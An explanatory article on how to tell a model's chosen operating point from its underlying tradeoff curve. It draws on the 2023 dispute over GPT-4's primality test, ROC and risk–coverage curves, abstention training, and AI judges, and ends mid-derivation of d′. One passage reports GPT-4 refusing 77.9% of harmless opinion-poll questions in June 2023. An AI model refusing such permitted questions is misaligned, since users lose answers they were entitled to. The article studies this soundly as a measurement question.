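# Telling a chosen operating point from the position of the tradeoff curve in AI model evaluations

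## Why one score cannot show where a tradeoff curve lies

Evaluators usually report an AI model's failures as a rate, such as the share of harmful requests it answered, medical emergencies it missed, or factual questions it got wrong. Many of these rates trade off against another rate. A chatbot that refuses more readily turns down more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and a model that admits ignorance more often makes fewer false claims but answers fewer questions. Developers can shift this balance by rewording an instruction or moving a cut-off, without necessarily making the model better or worse at distinguishing, for example, harmful requests from harmless ones. A bad rate may therefore reflect a balance that is easy to change, or a model that confuses the two kinds of case so often that no balance would give good results. The methods for telling these explanations apart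 come mostly from signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the mid-twentieth century and which psychologists and physicians later adopted for studies of perception and for diagnostic tests.

### The prime-number dispute over GPT-4

In July 2023, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared that year's March and June versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable language model. In one test, the researchers asked each version whether each of 500 numbers was prime. The March version got 97.6% right and the June version 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*. The paper set off an argument about whether GPT-4 was getting worse, and journalists were soon asking in headlines whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

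The 500 numbers in the primality test from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) were all prime. The study used only primes to examine the false justifications that models give for wrong answers. A model that wrongly denies that 9677 is prime will usually offer a factorisation that anyone can check (GPT-4 offered 13 × 745). Having the same correct answer to every question does no harm for that purpose, but it makes the test close to useless as a measure of accuracy, because a program that always prints "prime" scores 100%.

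Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made this point in Normal Tech's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They also ran the missing half of the test, using 500 composite numbers in the same range, each the product of two primes above 30. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that these were prime too, and the June version almost always answered "composite". GPT-3.5, the older model behind ChatGPT, had changed in the opposite direction. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were equally bad at the task and that OpenAI's updates had changed only their default answer. Kapoor speculated to Scientific American that the mix of primes and composites in OpenAI's later training data might have caused the change, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this.

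Chen and colleagues revised their paper, adding 500 composites of their own. On the full 1,000 numbers, the model's March version scored 84.0% and its June version 51.1%. A version that always gives the same answer would score 50% on this set, which is consistent with June's score but not March's.

### Two rates instead of one

Interpreting the revised result requires two rates for each version. If "prime" is the response of interest, the hit rate is the share of primes that the model labels prime, and the false-alarm rate is the share of composites that it labels prime. A model's operating point is the pair of rates it shows under one fixed configuration, meaning one prompt, one set of sampling settings and one way of scoring the output. The revised text of *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* includes the counts for GPT-4, and three simple rules help in interpreting them.

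| | Primes called "prime" (of 500) | Composites called "prime" (of 500) | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 488 | 147 | 97.6% | 29.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 12 | 1 | 2.4% | 0.2% | 51.1% |
| Rule: always "prime" | 500 | 500 | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Rule: always "composite" | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Rule: "composite" if the number ends in an even digit or a 5, otherwise "prime" | 500 | about 163 | 100% | 32.6% | 83.7% |

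(The accuracies for GPT-4 are the published ones; the March counts on their own would give 84.1%.)

Suppose a model gave each number a score, such as the probability that it is prime. An evaluator could pick a threshold and count every number that scores above it as a "prime" answer. A very high threshold produces few hits and few false alarms, and lowering it produces more of both. Plotting the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which runs from the corner where the model never answers "prime" to the corner where it always does. Guessing gives the straight diagonal between those corners. The better the scores separate primes from composites, the further the curve bows towards the corner where every prime is a hit and no composite is a false alarm.

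A model's tradeoff curve, in the wider sense, consists of the best pairs of error rates that one fixed model can reach as its thresholds, instructions and other settings vary. An evaluator can also choose at random between two settings for each case, and so reach any point on the straight line between their two operating points. The best curve is therefore never worse than a straight line joining two of its points.

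Every ROC curve, good or bad, passes through the same two end corners. A model that always gives the same answer sits at one of them, so its score cannot show what the rest of its curve looks like. This is why the original test on primes in the 2023 dispute could not show a decline. It also means that Narayanan and Kapoor went a little too far in calling four versions equally bad at recognising primes. Under that prompt, all four nearly always gave one answer to the numbers Narayanan and Kapoor used, so their points were too close to the corners to show how their curves compared.

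### Did the June version lose anything?

In the revised test, the March version separated primes from composites to a useful degree, but the June version barely separated them. This is a real difference in discrimination at the two operating points, and the original test could not have shown it.

The choice of composites matters a good deal, though. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000. Of those 16,907 numbers, 11,401 end in an even digit or a 5, so they can be ruled out as primes by their last digit alone. A rule that called these composite and every other number prime would score 83.7% on a set split evenly between primes and composites, almost exactly what the March version scored. Narayanan and Kapoor had removed numbers with small factors to block such shortcuts. The two results are therefore compatible, because the March version may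 have recognised the easy composites and called the hard ones prime. In two responses that Chen and colleagues quote, it rejected 16450 as even and 9175 as divisible by 5, which fits this explanation.

The match in scores does not prove that the March version used only the last digit. It got 12 primes wrong, while the last-digit rule never gets a prime wrong. It also scored just 59.6% when the prompt didn't ask it to think step by step, although the last digits were as visible as before. The two teams also read its written working differently. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a response about 19997 that lists the primes up to 139 and then says that none of them divides it, without showing any division, which they took for a pretence of calculation. Chen and colleagues ran the same question again and got a response with a quotient for each divisor. In a small random sample of eight responses,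 they found the logic mostly sound and seven conclusions correct.

The drop from 84.0% to 51.1% does not show that the June version had a worse curve. The June version answered "prime" only 13 times in 1,000, and it was right 12 of those times. If an operator had kept the March version and randomly overruled 39 of every 40 "prime" answers, about 12 primes and between three and four composites would still have been labelled "prime". The June version gave that label to 12 primes and one composite, so it did no worse than the March version with random overruling, and a single ROC curve of the ordinary bowed shape could pass through both points. This argument depends on the June version having mislabelled only one composite, and it would fail if there had been four.

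The counts don't show that the curves were the same either. If the only way to adjust the June version had been to change some of its "not prime" answers to "prime" at random, raising its false-alarm rate to March's 29.4% would have brought its hit rate to about 31%, against March's 97.6%. Whether the June version could have done better than that depends on whether it had a graded preference for "prime" behind its one-word answers, which can't be determined from the answers alone. The standard formulas for sensitivity (how well a model separates the two kinds of case) and criterion (how ready it is to respond) yield a curve from a single point only by assuming the curve's shape.

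### Three explanations of a worse score

When a model's score on one kind of case gets worse, its operating point may have moved along the same tradeoff curve or fallen below it because of a bad configuration, or the curve itself may be worse.

A move along the curve lowers one error rate and raises the other. The change in GPT-4's refusals between March and June 2023 fits this pattern. Chen and colleagues asked it 100 questions that a model should not answer directly, and the share it answered fell from 21% to 5%. They also asked it 1,506 multiple-choice questions from public opinion polls, and the share it answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%. If we treat the poll questions as ones it should answer, its hit rate for refusals rose from 79% to 95% and its false-alarm rate rose from 2.4% to 77.9%. A general increase in readiness to refuse would produce both changes. So would two separate changes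 in training, and a June refusal that Chen and colleagues quote, in which GPT-4 disclaims having personal opinions, hints at a change specific to opinion questions. People also disagree about whether a chatbot should answer such questions, and anyone who thinks it should not would count the drop in poll answers as an improvement. If this was a move along a curve, the remedy is to make the model less ready to refuse and accept that it will answer more questions it shouldn't.

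Bad configuration is a different matter, because fixing it can lower both error rates at once or lower one at no cost to the other. The clearest case in the same paper concerns code. Chen and colleagues sent GPT-4's solutions to 50 easy programming problems straight to an automatic judge, which accepted 52% of the March solutions and 10% of the June ones. The June version had begun to wrap its code in formatting marks, and the judge could not run the result. Once the researchers stripped out everything that was not code, March stayed at 52% and June rose to 70%. The score had fallen by four fifths while the programs had got better. (Chen and colleagues still count the marks as a fault, reasonably enough, since the prompt had asked for code only.)

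Configuration can also make an update look like a bigger improvement than it is. On questions that require several searches of Wikipedia, GPT-4 inside a ready-made search program matched the reference answer 1.2% of the time in March and 37.8% in June. In the example Chen and colleagues print, the March version had found the right answer, but the program failed to parse it. So at least some of the gain came from output in a format the program could read.

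Asking a model to think step by step is also a setting. Zhang and colleagues found GPT-4 wrong on 374 of their 500 primes when they asked directly and on 37 when they added "Let's think step by step". That result alone has the same defect as the original test of March against June, because a general shift towards answering "yes" would be enough to produce it. But Zhang and colleagues also had two sets of 500 questions, one about US senators and one about airline connections, for which the correct answer was always "no". The same phrase cut GPT-4's errors from 435 to 0 on the senators and from 442 to 21 on the flights, whereas a general shift towards "yes" would have increased them. A separate bias on each task is conceivable, but better discrimination is a simpler explanation. It is also consistent with the explanation Zhang and colleagues give. GPT-4 opened with "Yes" or "No" in more than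 95% of its direct answers, and its type of network cannot test a large number for primality in the single step of computation that produces the first word. Writing out the working first gives it more steps.

Configuration is therefore a serious candidate for explaining GPT-4's drop in accuracy on primes. When asked to reason, the June version largely failed to do so in writing, and its answers averaged 3.9 characters, against 638.3 in March. The request raised the March version's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points and the June version's by 0.1. The pattern is clearer in a second task, in which Chen and colleagues asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a given interval (a number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits ends at 1). With the request to reason, accuracy fell from 83.6% in March to 35.2% in June. Without it, accuracy rose slightly, from 27.0% to 32.0%.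 The June version had mostly stopped writing out its working. A different prompt might have restored this, but neither the paper nor the reply reports a search for one, and a fair comparison would have needed equal effort to get the best out of each version.

The remaining explanation is a worse curve, meaning that no available setting recovers the old pair of rates. This is the hardest explanation to establish, because the evidence for it is a failure to find such a setting. Narayanan and Kapoor give a general reason to doubt it here. They argue that a model acquires its capabilities in an initial training run that takes months and that developers never repeat, while the cheap, regular fine-tuning that follows mainly alters behaviour. On this view, updates move a model's operating point much more often than its curve. That is a sensible starting assumption, but they also say that fine-tuning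 can suppress capabilities. If no prompt or threshold brings out a capability, users have lost it and the tradeoff curve has moved, even if the capability survives somewhere in the network.

### One model's curve and the training frontier

If a model's curve is poor, evaluators can also ask whether anyone could have trained a better model. The training frontier consists of the best pairs of error rates that any model could reach with the training methods of the time. The operating points of existing models are known to be reachable, but they give only a lower bound on how good the frontier is. Nobody can train every possible model, so a better one may always turn up.

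The March version of GPT-4 provides such a proof. It called 97.6% of those primes prime at a false-alarm rate of 29.4%, so that performance was achievable in 2023. Even if the June version's curve really was worse on these numbers, the limits of the field's methods did not force the loss, at least if recognising primes was the only goal. OpenAI had other goals too. Its staff acknowledged that July that most measures had improved while performance on some tasks might have got worse. Kathleen McKeown, a computer scientist at Columbia University, suggested to Scientific American that training against offensive answers might have accidentally made GPT-4 terser about primes. James Zou, who co-wrote the paper, compared fine-tuning to gene editing, where a change made for one purpose can have effects elsewhere, and said researchers were still looking for a way to make such changes without side effects.

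If McKeown's guess is right, the position of the frontier depends on whether any 2023 training method could have produced a model with both firmer refusals and full working on primes. The June version gained on refusals and lost on primes, but it is the result of one training run, and a different run might have achieved both. Zou's remarks suggest that developers had no reliable way to do this, which doesn't mean it was impossible.

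The remedy depends on what produced the score. An operator who dislikes where a model sits on its curve can change a threshold or an instruction and accept more of the other error. If a prompt or a parser is holding the model below its curve, someone has to fix that prompt or parser, which is usually easy and doesn't increase either error. If the curve itself lies below the known frontier, the developer can retrain the model with existing methods or return to an earlier version. New research is needed only when the curve is at the frontier, where adjusting the settings merely exchanges one error for another. A laboratory that mistakes one situation for another could spend months researching a problem that one sentence in a prompt would have solved, or keep adjusting the settings of a model that is simply poor at the task and report only the error that decreased each time.

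### Failures that trade against nothing

Some errors can be corrected without causing more errors of the opposite kind. When the March version of GPT-4 checked whether 4323 is prime, it tried dividing by 3, wrote that the result was 1441 with a remainder, and declared the number prime. In fact, 3 × 1441 is exactly 4323. Chen and colleagues note that the method was correct and only the arithmetic was wrong. Correcting the division removes a false alarm without losing any hits, because identifying a prime never depends on a wrong division. Many of the factorisations that Zhang and colleagues collected are similar. In a fresh session, GPT-4 marked its own false factors as wrong in 346 of the 374 cases where it had said a prime was not prime. Asking it to check would have taken more computing time and money, but would not have added another kind of error.

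An evaluator who believes that two error rates trade off against each other has to show it. A rise in one rate and a fall in the other between two versions of a model is not enough, because an update changes many things at once. A more direct test is to hold the model fixed, vary its settings one at a time, and look for any setting that lowers one error rate without raising the other. If one turns up, the model was below its curve and the supposed tradeoff was not yet binding. If a wide search finds none, that is some evidence that the tradeoff is real for that model, though perhaps not for the next one. Even a real tradeoff need not be inherent in the task. A few lines of code can sort every number between 1,000 and 20,000 into primes and composites without error, so any tradeoff GPT-4 faced on those numbers came from GPT-4 and how people were using it.

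## Tracing a curve by moving a threshold over scores

A threshold is the easiest setting to vary on a fixed model, because an evaluator can try every value without running the model again. This requires a graded score for each case, such as an estimated probability that a request is harmful, but many tests record only a yes or a no.

### From scores to a curve

The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect cases of both kinds with known labels, run the model on each under one fixed configuration, and record the score.
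2. Sort the cases from the highest score to the lowest.
3. Start with the threshold above the top score, so that no case triggers a response, and lower it past one distinct score at a time. Cases with equal scores cross it together.
4. After each move, work out the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and plot the pair.

Suppose a model estimates how likely each of ten requests is to be harmful, and four of them are. A threshold on these estimates determines which requests the model refuses. The last column of the table counts one penalty point for each harmless request refused and ten for each harmful request answered.

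| Refuse at or above | Request with that score | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (no refusals) | – | 0% | 0% | 40 |
| 0.99 | harmful | 25% | 0% | 30 |
| 0.97 | harmful | 50% | 0% | 20 |
| 0.95 | harmless | 50% | 17% | 21 |
| 0.90 | harmful | 75% | 17% | 11 |
| 0.80 | harmless | 75% | 33% | 12 |
| 0.70 | harmless | 75% | 50% | 13 |
| 0.60 | harmful | 100% | 50% | 3 |
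| 0.40 | harmless | 100% | 67% | 4 |
| 0.30 | harmless | 100% | 83% | 5 |
| 0.20 | harmless | 100% | 100% | 6 |

One possible score is the average log-probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer. Language models compute a probability for each token as they write, so this score requires no extra model runs if the developer exposes those probabilities. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tested it on six open models with one to eight billion parameters in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?* The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one, ranged from 73% to 86% across the models. Guessing would give 50%.

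An evaluator can also ask the model how confident it is. The number usually refers to the answer the model chose, so a "no" with 95% confidence must be converted to a 5% probability of "yes" before it goes into the sorted list. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, argue that skipping this conversion is one reason stated confidence has a worse reputation than it deserves. A related score, P(True), is obtained by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and reading the probability the model assigns to the word "True".

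Other scores are based on agreement among sampled answers or on the network's internal activations, also called hidden states. To compute semantic entropy, the evaluator samples, say, ten answers to the same question, groups them by meaning, and calculates −Σ p log p over the groups' shares p. The result is 0 if all ten agree and about 2.3 if all ten differ, so low entropy counts as high confidence. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states to predict whether an answer is correct. Training it requires answers labelled as correct or incorrect.

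These scores can rank the same answers quite differently, so the curve from a sweep depends on the score as well as the model. In the tests by Asaria and colleagues, 36% of all items were wrong answers with log-probabilities too high for the signal to flag. Raising the threshold far enough to catch them would also discard many correct answers, but another score might separate some of the wrong answers from the correct ones. The curve from any one score is therefore a lower bound on what the model could do with a better score.

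### Setting the threshold from the costs of errors

If the score is a true probability, the costs of the two errors determine where to cut. Let p be the probability that a case calls for a response, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, with correct decisions costing nothing. Responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and not responding has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Responding is cheaper when

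p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a miss is ten times worse than a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%, so the model should respond even to cases that probably don't call for it. If a false alarm is ten times worse, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. The threshold depends only on how bad the two errors are relative to each other, so doubling the harm of both doesn't change it.

The same reasoning applies when a model must choose between answering a question and abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a scoring rule that gives 1 − τ points for a correct answer, −τ for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct then has an expected score of p − τ, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p exceeds τ. If a correct answer earns 1 point instead, the penalty for a wrong one that keeps the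 same threshold is τ/(1 − τ), which is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5, 3 at 0.75 and 9 at 0.9. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits the rule to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify.

The formula gives the wrong threshold if the scores are not true probabilities. In the table of ten requests, a threshold of 1/11 would refuse everything, at a cost of 6, while a threshold of 0.60 would cost 3. The scores are too high overall, averaging 0.68 when only 40% of the requests are harmful.

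### Why a miscalibrated score can still give a valid curve

The sweep uses only the order of the scores, so any transformation that keeps that order leaves the curve unchanged. For example, squaring every score in the table would turn 0.60 into 0.36 and 0.95 into about 0.90, but the requests would cross the threshold in the same sequence and produce the same pairs of rates. Scores can therefore be badly miscalibrated, with cases scored at 90% turning out positive far less often than that, and still trace the same curve as calibrated scores that rank the cases in the same order.

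The distortion has to be the same for all cases, though. A model might be overconfident about geography and well calibrated about sport. Its scores could then rank the answers correctly within each subject. But if an evaluator pools the subjects, wrong geography answers could score above correct sports answers, which would make the pooled curve worse.

Miscalibration causes harm when someone uses the scores to choose a threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with three to eight billion parameters on short factual questions, giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.75 for abstaining. Answering whenever raw P(True) exceeded 0.75 earned 0.650 points a question, less than the 0.75 earned by never answering. Moon then recalibrated the score, using labelled answers to estimate how often answers with a given P(True) were correct. The recalibrated version answered 46%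 of questions at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9, with accuracies of 71%, 82% and 89%. On average it beat never answering at all three thresholds, although by only 0.001 points at the highest.

### AI judges behind an interface

The interfaces to many commercial models return text but no probabilities. An evaluator can still get a curve by asking for a grade on a fixed scale instead of a verdict, then moving a threshold across the grades. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, did this with seven AI judges, which are language models that grade text, often written by other models.

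The researchers tested whether the judges could tell when a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Some of their edits made a sentence overreach, for instance by deleting a "may" or changing "some" to "all", and should change the verdict. Others altered only formatting, formality or clause order, and should not change it. Three human annotators checked what each edit did to the claim, which left 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that did not. A judge's hit rate is the share of the 246 claim-changing edits that changed its verdict, and its false-alarm rate is the share of the other 96 that did.

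Chen, Chen and colleagues prove that a judge with a higher hit rate than its rival at their default thresholds can still have the worse tradeoff curve throughout. For example, one judge's hit rate might equal its false-alarm rate at every threshold, which is no better than guessing, while a rival's false-alarm rate is five percentage points lower at any given hit rate. If the guessing judge has a lenient default threshold, it might flag 90% of the real changes and 90% of the harmless edits. If the rival has a strict one, it might flag 10% of the real changes and 5% of the harmless edits. Ranking the two by hit rate would put the guessing judge ahead, 90% to 10%, even though the rival has the better curve. Chen, Chen and colleagues show that this reversal is possible but don't estimate how often it occurs.

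To avoid this problem in their own results, the researchers cut each judge's grades so that its false-alarm rate was at most 10%:

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Usable thresholds | Same grade when asked again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.1% | 8.3% | 9 | 41% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 44.7% | 9.4% | 7 | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 40.8% | 3.2% | 6 | 100% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 30.9% | 4.2% | 4 | 96% |
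| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 24.5% | 9.4% | 9 | 68% |
| GLM-4.7 Flash | 16.8% | 2.1% | 2 | 98% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 9.3% | 2.1% | 6 | 97% |

Some of these comparisons are straightforward. Nemotron and DeepSeek have the same false-alarm rate, and Nemotron catches nearly twice as many real changes. Claude Haiku has a higher hit rate and a lower false-alarm rate than either. Other comparisons are harder because false-alarm rates under the 10% ceiling still range from 2.1% to 9.4%. If someone discarded three quarters of Haiku's flags at random, its false-alarm rate would fall to about 2.1% and its hit rate to about 14%. That hit rate is still above Llama 4 Scout's but below GLM's, so these points alone don't show that Haiku has a better curve than GLM. The false-alarm rates also rest on very few edits, since 2.1% is two edits out of 96 and 8.3% is eight.

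### Coverage and risk

For factual questions, evaluators usually plot a different pair of rates. Coverage, c, is the share of questions that the model answers. Risk, r, is the share of those answers that are wrong, and r(c) is the risk at coverage c. Withholding the least confident answers lowers coverage, and it lowers risk too if the score is any good. The area under the risk–coverage curve,

AURC = ∫ r(c) dc, from c = 0 to c = 1,

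summarises the whole sweep, and lower is better. In practice, an evaluator sorts the answers by confidence and averages the risk among the top one, the top two, and so on down to the full list. If five answers in order of confidence are right, right, wrong, right and wrong, those risks are 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, and the AURC is about 0.20.

An ROC curve for the same answers depends only on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. The risk–coverage curve also depends on the share of answers that are right, so a model that answers more questions correctly can have a better curve even if its score separates them no better.

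*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a single score can mislead. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 10,000 questions, the first model gives 495 correct answers and 5 wrong ones, and the second gives 7,200 correct and 800 wrong. The first model answers a smaller share of all questions wrongly (0.05% against 8%), but it also answers a smaller share correctly (4.95% against 72%).

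We can't tell from these scores which model is better at abstaining on the questions it would get wrong. The bolder model might also reach 99% if it gave only its 500 most confident answers, provided those included no more than 5 of its 800 mistakes. If its confidence were unrelated to accuracy, they would include about 50. To match the bolder model at 80% coverage, the cautious one would have to get 6,705 of its next 7,500 answers right, or about 89%. The published figures don't show whether either model could do this, but they are enough to choose between the models as they stand once someone sets a penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer is worth one point and an abstention nothing, the bolder model is the better choice unless the penalty is more than about 8.4 points.

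### Answering better or abstaining better

Developers have two ways to make a model abstain. In post-hoc selection, the model answers every question, and a separate step withholds answers that score below a threshold. In abstention training, the model learns when to respond "I don't know." Zhang, Wang and colleagues compared the two using TruthRL, a training method that rewards a correct answer with +1, an abstention with 0 and a wrong answer with −1. They tested three open models with seven or eight billion parameters on three sets of factual questions, giving nine pairings of model and question set.

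A model trained with TruthRL shows only one operating point, so the researchers matched the number of answers. If the trained model answered k questions, they compared its error rate with that of the k most confident answers from the model before TruthRL training. TruthRL's error rate averaged 26.9% across the nine pairings, compared with 31.3% for post-hoc selection with semantic entropy. The usual interpretation would be that learning to abstain works better than applying an outside threshold.

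The researchers then split the risk into its sources. Suppose the starting model gets a share r₀ of all N questions wrong when it answers everything. Training may correct some of those r₀N errors and may break some answers that were right. Abstention removes an error whenever it withholds an answer that was wrong. Subtracting both effects from r₀N and dividing by the cN questions that remain gives

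r(c) = r₀/c − A − D × (1 − c)/c.

Here A is answering ability, the number of answers corrected minus the number made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. D is distinguishing ability, the share of withheld questions that the starting model got wrong. The split is exact. At a given coverage, r₀/c and (1 − c)/c are the same for both methods, so any difference in risk must come from A or D.

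With the model Qwen2.5-7B on the question set TriviaQA, TruthRL answered 72.7% of questions. The published figures imply that r₀ was about 39.8%, so r₀/c is 54.7% and (1 − c)/c is 0.376. Post-hoc selection doesn't change the answers, so its A is zero. With semantic entropy its D was 86.8%, so its risk is 54.7 − 0.376 × 86.8, or 22.1%. TruthRL had an A of 6.1% and a D of 86.2%, so its risk is 54.7 − 6.1 − 0.376 × 86.2, or 16.2%. TruthRL's whole advantage came from better answers, since it was very slightly worse at choosing what to withhold.

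The other pairings are similar. Distinguishing ability averaged 84.64% for post-hoc selection with semantic entropy and 84.29% for TruthRL, and the two never differed by more than 1.4 percentage points. TruthRL's answering ability was positive in all nine pairings and averaged 5.07%.

The near tie depends on the score. Post-hoc selection had a distinguishing ability of only 59.47% with average log-probability and 74.84% with P(True). Semantic entropy requires ten extra samples per question, while TruthRL decides within a single answer. A probe reached about the same risk as semantic entropy with very little extra computing, but training it requires labeled answers. The measure may also overstate TruthRL's distinguishing ability, because it checks each withheld question against the starting model's answer. TruthRL therefore gets credit for withholding a question even if training had since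 taught it to answer that question.

If abstention training helps mainly by improving the answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and use a threshold to decide when the model abstains. Zhang, Wang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They trained the same starting models on the same data, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else, and then set a threshold on a probe. In 27 matched comparisons with TruthRL, which covered three settings of its reward for abstaining, TAPS had the lower risk in 17, and its risk was 1.5 points lower on average over all 27. TAPS also beat two other abstention-training methods, R-Tuning and UCPO, by averages of 8.1 and 9.4 points, although post-hoc selection on the untrained models had already beaten both.

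TAPS's average lead over TruthRL came entirely from one model, Qwen3-8B, where TAPS was ahead by about 5 points. On the other two models, it was 0.3 points behind. The evidence that TAPS can match TruthRL is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is better. The experiments also cover only short factual questions and fairly small models.

### Trained models that cannot move

TAPS is clearly easier to control than a model trained to abstain. Its operator can set any coverage by moving the threshold, whereas changing the trained model's coverage requires retraining, and even that does little. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained versions of TruthRL with rewards for abstaining of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, and in eight of the nine pairings of model and question set, the three versions' coverage differed by less than five percentage points. In the ninth, Llama-3.1-8B on PopQA, coverage rose from 38.2%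 to 45.5% as the reward for abstaining increased, when it should have fallen.

In a wider sweep on Qwen2.5-7B, the trained model answered nearly everything when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for a wrong answer. Coverage dropped abruptly at −0.9, then changed only a little at −0.75, −0.5 and 0, not always downwards. Tracing such a model's curve by changing the reward would produce a cluster of points and a large gap.

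An evaluator can add a threshold to a model that already abstains, but this traces only part of a curve. The threshold can withhold more answers but cannot recover ones the model never gave, so the curve stops at the model's own coverage. With such a threshold added, TruthRL on Qwen3-8B was not consistently better or worse than TAPS. On TriviaQA the two curves largely overlapped. On the other two question sets, TruthRL was competitive and sometimes better at low coverage, while TAPS was better towards the upper end of the coverage range that both curves reached.

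### Coarse scores

A sweep can produce only as many points as the score has distinct values. Sun and colleagues tested nine models on three sets of yes-or-no tasks and found that stated confidence ranked cases surprisingly well but offered a median of six thresholds, with a range from 1 to 13. For a typical model and task, 58% of cases shared the most common value. An operator who wants to automate the most confident 70% of cases may have to choose between, say, 40% and 95%. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports similar behaviour on a scale from 0 to 100. Six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 values, and the three most common values made up more than 78% of each model's responses.

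When Sun and colleagues asked for confidence to three decimal places, the ranking got worse in all six cases they tried. Combining ten queries per case instead of one, with a fitted formula, raised the median number of thresholds from 6 to 228. However, compared with a single stated confidence, this improved the area under the risk–coverage curve in only 10 of 25 pairings and worsened it in 12, and the declines tended to occur with stronger models.

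Choosing at random between neighbouring thresholds fills the gaps in the curve, but it treats cases with identical scores differently. It may also understate the model's performance, since a finer score could have revealed a curve that rises above the straight line between two points. Having many thresholds does not guarantee reliable scores. In the AI-judge study, Claude Haiku had nine usable thresholds but gave the same text the same grade only 41% of the time, even with the sampling temperature set to zero.

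### Stated scores that do not govern the model's decisions

A curve built from stated confidence describes the model combined with an outside threshold. It does not predict what the model will do when it is told the threshold and left to decide for itself. Moon tested this with a prompt that also told the models to reply with only an answer or "I abstain". Raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made them abstain more, but the abstention rate fell by 0.8 percentage points. Without that reply instruction, the models answered only about six points more often when their stated confidence was above the threshold than when it was below. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models did not abstain when their stated confidence and the penalty for errors called for it, even though their stated confidence held steady as the penalty rose and so still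 gave them the information they needed.

Stated confidence is still relevant to behaviour. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence and a calibrated confidence based on log-probabilities each helped to predict when a model abstained, even after allowing for the other. The two correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. A model's decisions may therefore draw on several signals, including stated confidence. If a developer deploys a model without an outside threshold, its operating point may lie well off the curve that an evaluator traced from its stated scores, and only a direct test of its behaviour can locate that point.

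### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Tracing a curve requires labelled cases, and choosing the best threshold from those same cases gives too optimistic a result, because the threshold fits their chance features as well as the model's real behaviour. Sun and colleagues report the highest coverage that each score reached on the test set with at most 5% of answers wrong, and they rightly label it an upper bound that an operator should not expect to match. An operator has to choose the threshold on one set of cases and measure the error rates on another.

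Even a separate set may not be enough if it differs from the cases the model will be used on. Moon recalibrated P(True) on TriviaQA and applied a threshold of 0.75 to PopQA. The system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than it would have by never answering. When Moon recalibrated on PopQA and applied the threshold to TriviaQA, it was too strict, which did less harm. The number of labelled cases also matters. For one seven-billion-parameter model, a threshold of 0.75 did worse than never answering when Moon recalibrated on 100 labelled questions, but better with 200.

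A comparison at matched coverage largely avoids this problem. The evaluator needs only the scores to find the k most confident answers, so they can set the threshold before looking at which answers are right. To match two models on risk, however, the evaluator has to know which answers are wrong before setting the threshold.

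## Estimating a curve from a single observed point

Published evaluations seldom include the scores needed for a threshold sweep. A typical safety test reports only the shares of harmful and harmless requests that a model refused. Suppose model A refuses 95% of harmful requests and 30% of harmless ones, while model B refuses 85% and 5%. A refuses more of both, so these rates alone don't show which model has the better tradeoff curve. To compare the curves, an evaluator has to predict how one model would perform at the other's false-alarm rate. Signal detection theory provides a way to do this from a single pair of rates, but only by assuming the shape of the curve.

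### Two overlapping distributions

In the theory, each case produces evidence measured as a single number, and the observer responds whenever that number exceeds a criterion. For refusals, the evidence is how harmful a request looks to the model. Values for harmless requests are spread around a low average, and those for harmful requests around a higher one. The distributions overlap because some harmless requests look dangerous (asking how to kill a Python process, for instance) and some harmful ones look innocent. The hit rate is the fraction of the harmful distribution above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate is the fraction of the harmless distribution above it.

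In the simplest version, both distributions are normal and have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of measurement. Let z(p) be the point on a standard normal distribution with a share p of the distribution below it, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.95) is 1.64 and z(0.05) is −1.64. If the criterion lies x units above the harmless average, then z(FA) = −x, where FA is the false-alarm rate. If the harmful average lies d′ units above the harmless one, then z(H) = d′ − x, where H is the hit rate. Subtracting one from the other eliminates the unknown x:

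d′ = z(H) − z(FA).

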